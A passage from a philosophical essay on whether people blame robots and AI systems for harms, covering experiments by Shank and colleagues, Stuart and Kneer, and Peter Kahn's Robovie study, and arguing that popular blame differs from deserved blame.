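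Experiments whose scenarios include people avoid this problem. Stuart and Kneer describe one by Shank, DeSanti and Maninger in which an AI system acted alone, acted under a person's supervision or only gave a person advice. Participants typically thought the AI was less at fault than the person, but still somewhat at fault. Stuart and Kneer also cite research showing that the more people blame an AI system, the less they blame its owners, users or designers. This gives some support to Véliz's worry that blaming algorithms lets people escape responsibility.

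In the torture-robot case, an experimenter would need to let people blame at least the man in the room and the person who wrote the rules, as well as the robot. If people blamed the robot heavily when it was the only candidate, but hardly at all once they heard that the writer had wanted the victim to suffer, they were probably just looking for a culprit. If they still blamed the robot as much, their answers would be harder to explain this way.

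### Popular blame and deserved blame

Suppose researchers solved all these problems and found that most people still blamed the torture robot, while accepting that it didn't understand or want anything. This would be a serious difficulty for philosophers who claim that blame, in the ordinary sense, is a response to ill will or indifference. They could say that people were speaking loosely, like someone who swears at a printer. But if people insisted that they meant it, the philosophers might have to admit that their concept of blame was narrower than the one most people use.

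Even then, the robot might not deserve the blame. A whole town can blame a man for a fire he didn't start, and a survey of the town would show only what people thought of him. Stuart and Kneer accept in their early draft that people's willingness to blame machines "does not settle the question" of whether machines are proper objects of blame. But they add that the "court of public opinion" often decides who is blameworthy. Public opinion does decide who gets blamed, which can matter a great deal to a robot's makers. That is a reason to find out what people think, but it doesn't show that they are right.

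Peter Kahn's work shows that whether people blame a machine is a different question from whether it is responsible. Most of the students in his experiment held the robot Robovie accountable. But if he and Batya Friedman are right that intentional states require experience, and accountability requires intentions, the students were wrong, since Robovie presumably experienced nothing.

Experiments could still affect what we think machines deserve by showing that some of our judgments are unreliable. If people blame a boxy robot more than a humanoid one for the same choice, at least one of those judgments is probably wrong, since the shape of a robot's body shouldn't change what it deserves. If people really blame a robot less because a dry season made its neighbours ill, it is hard to believe they are responding to anything about the robot.
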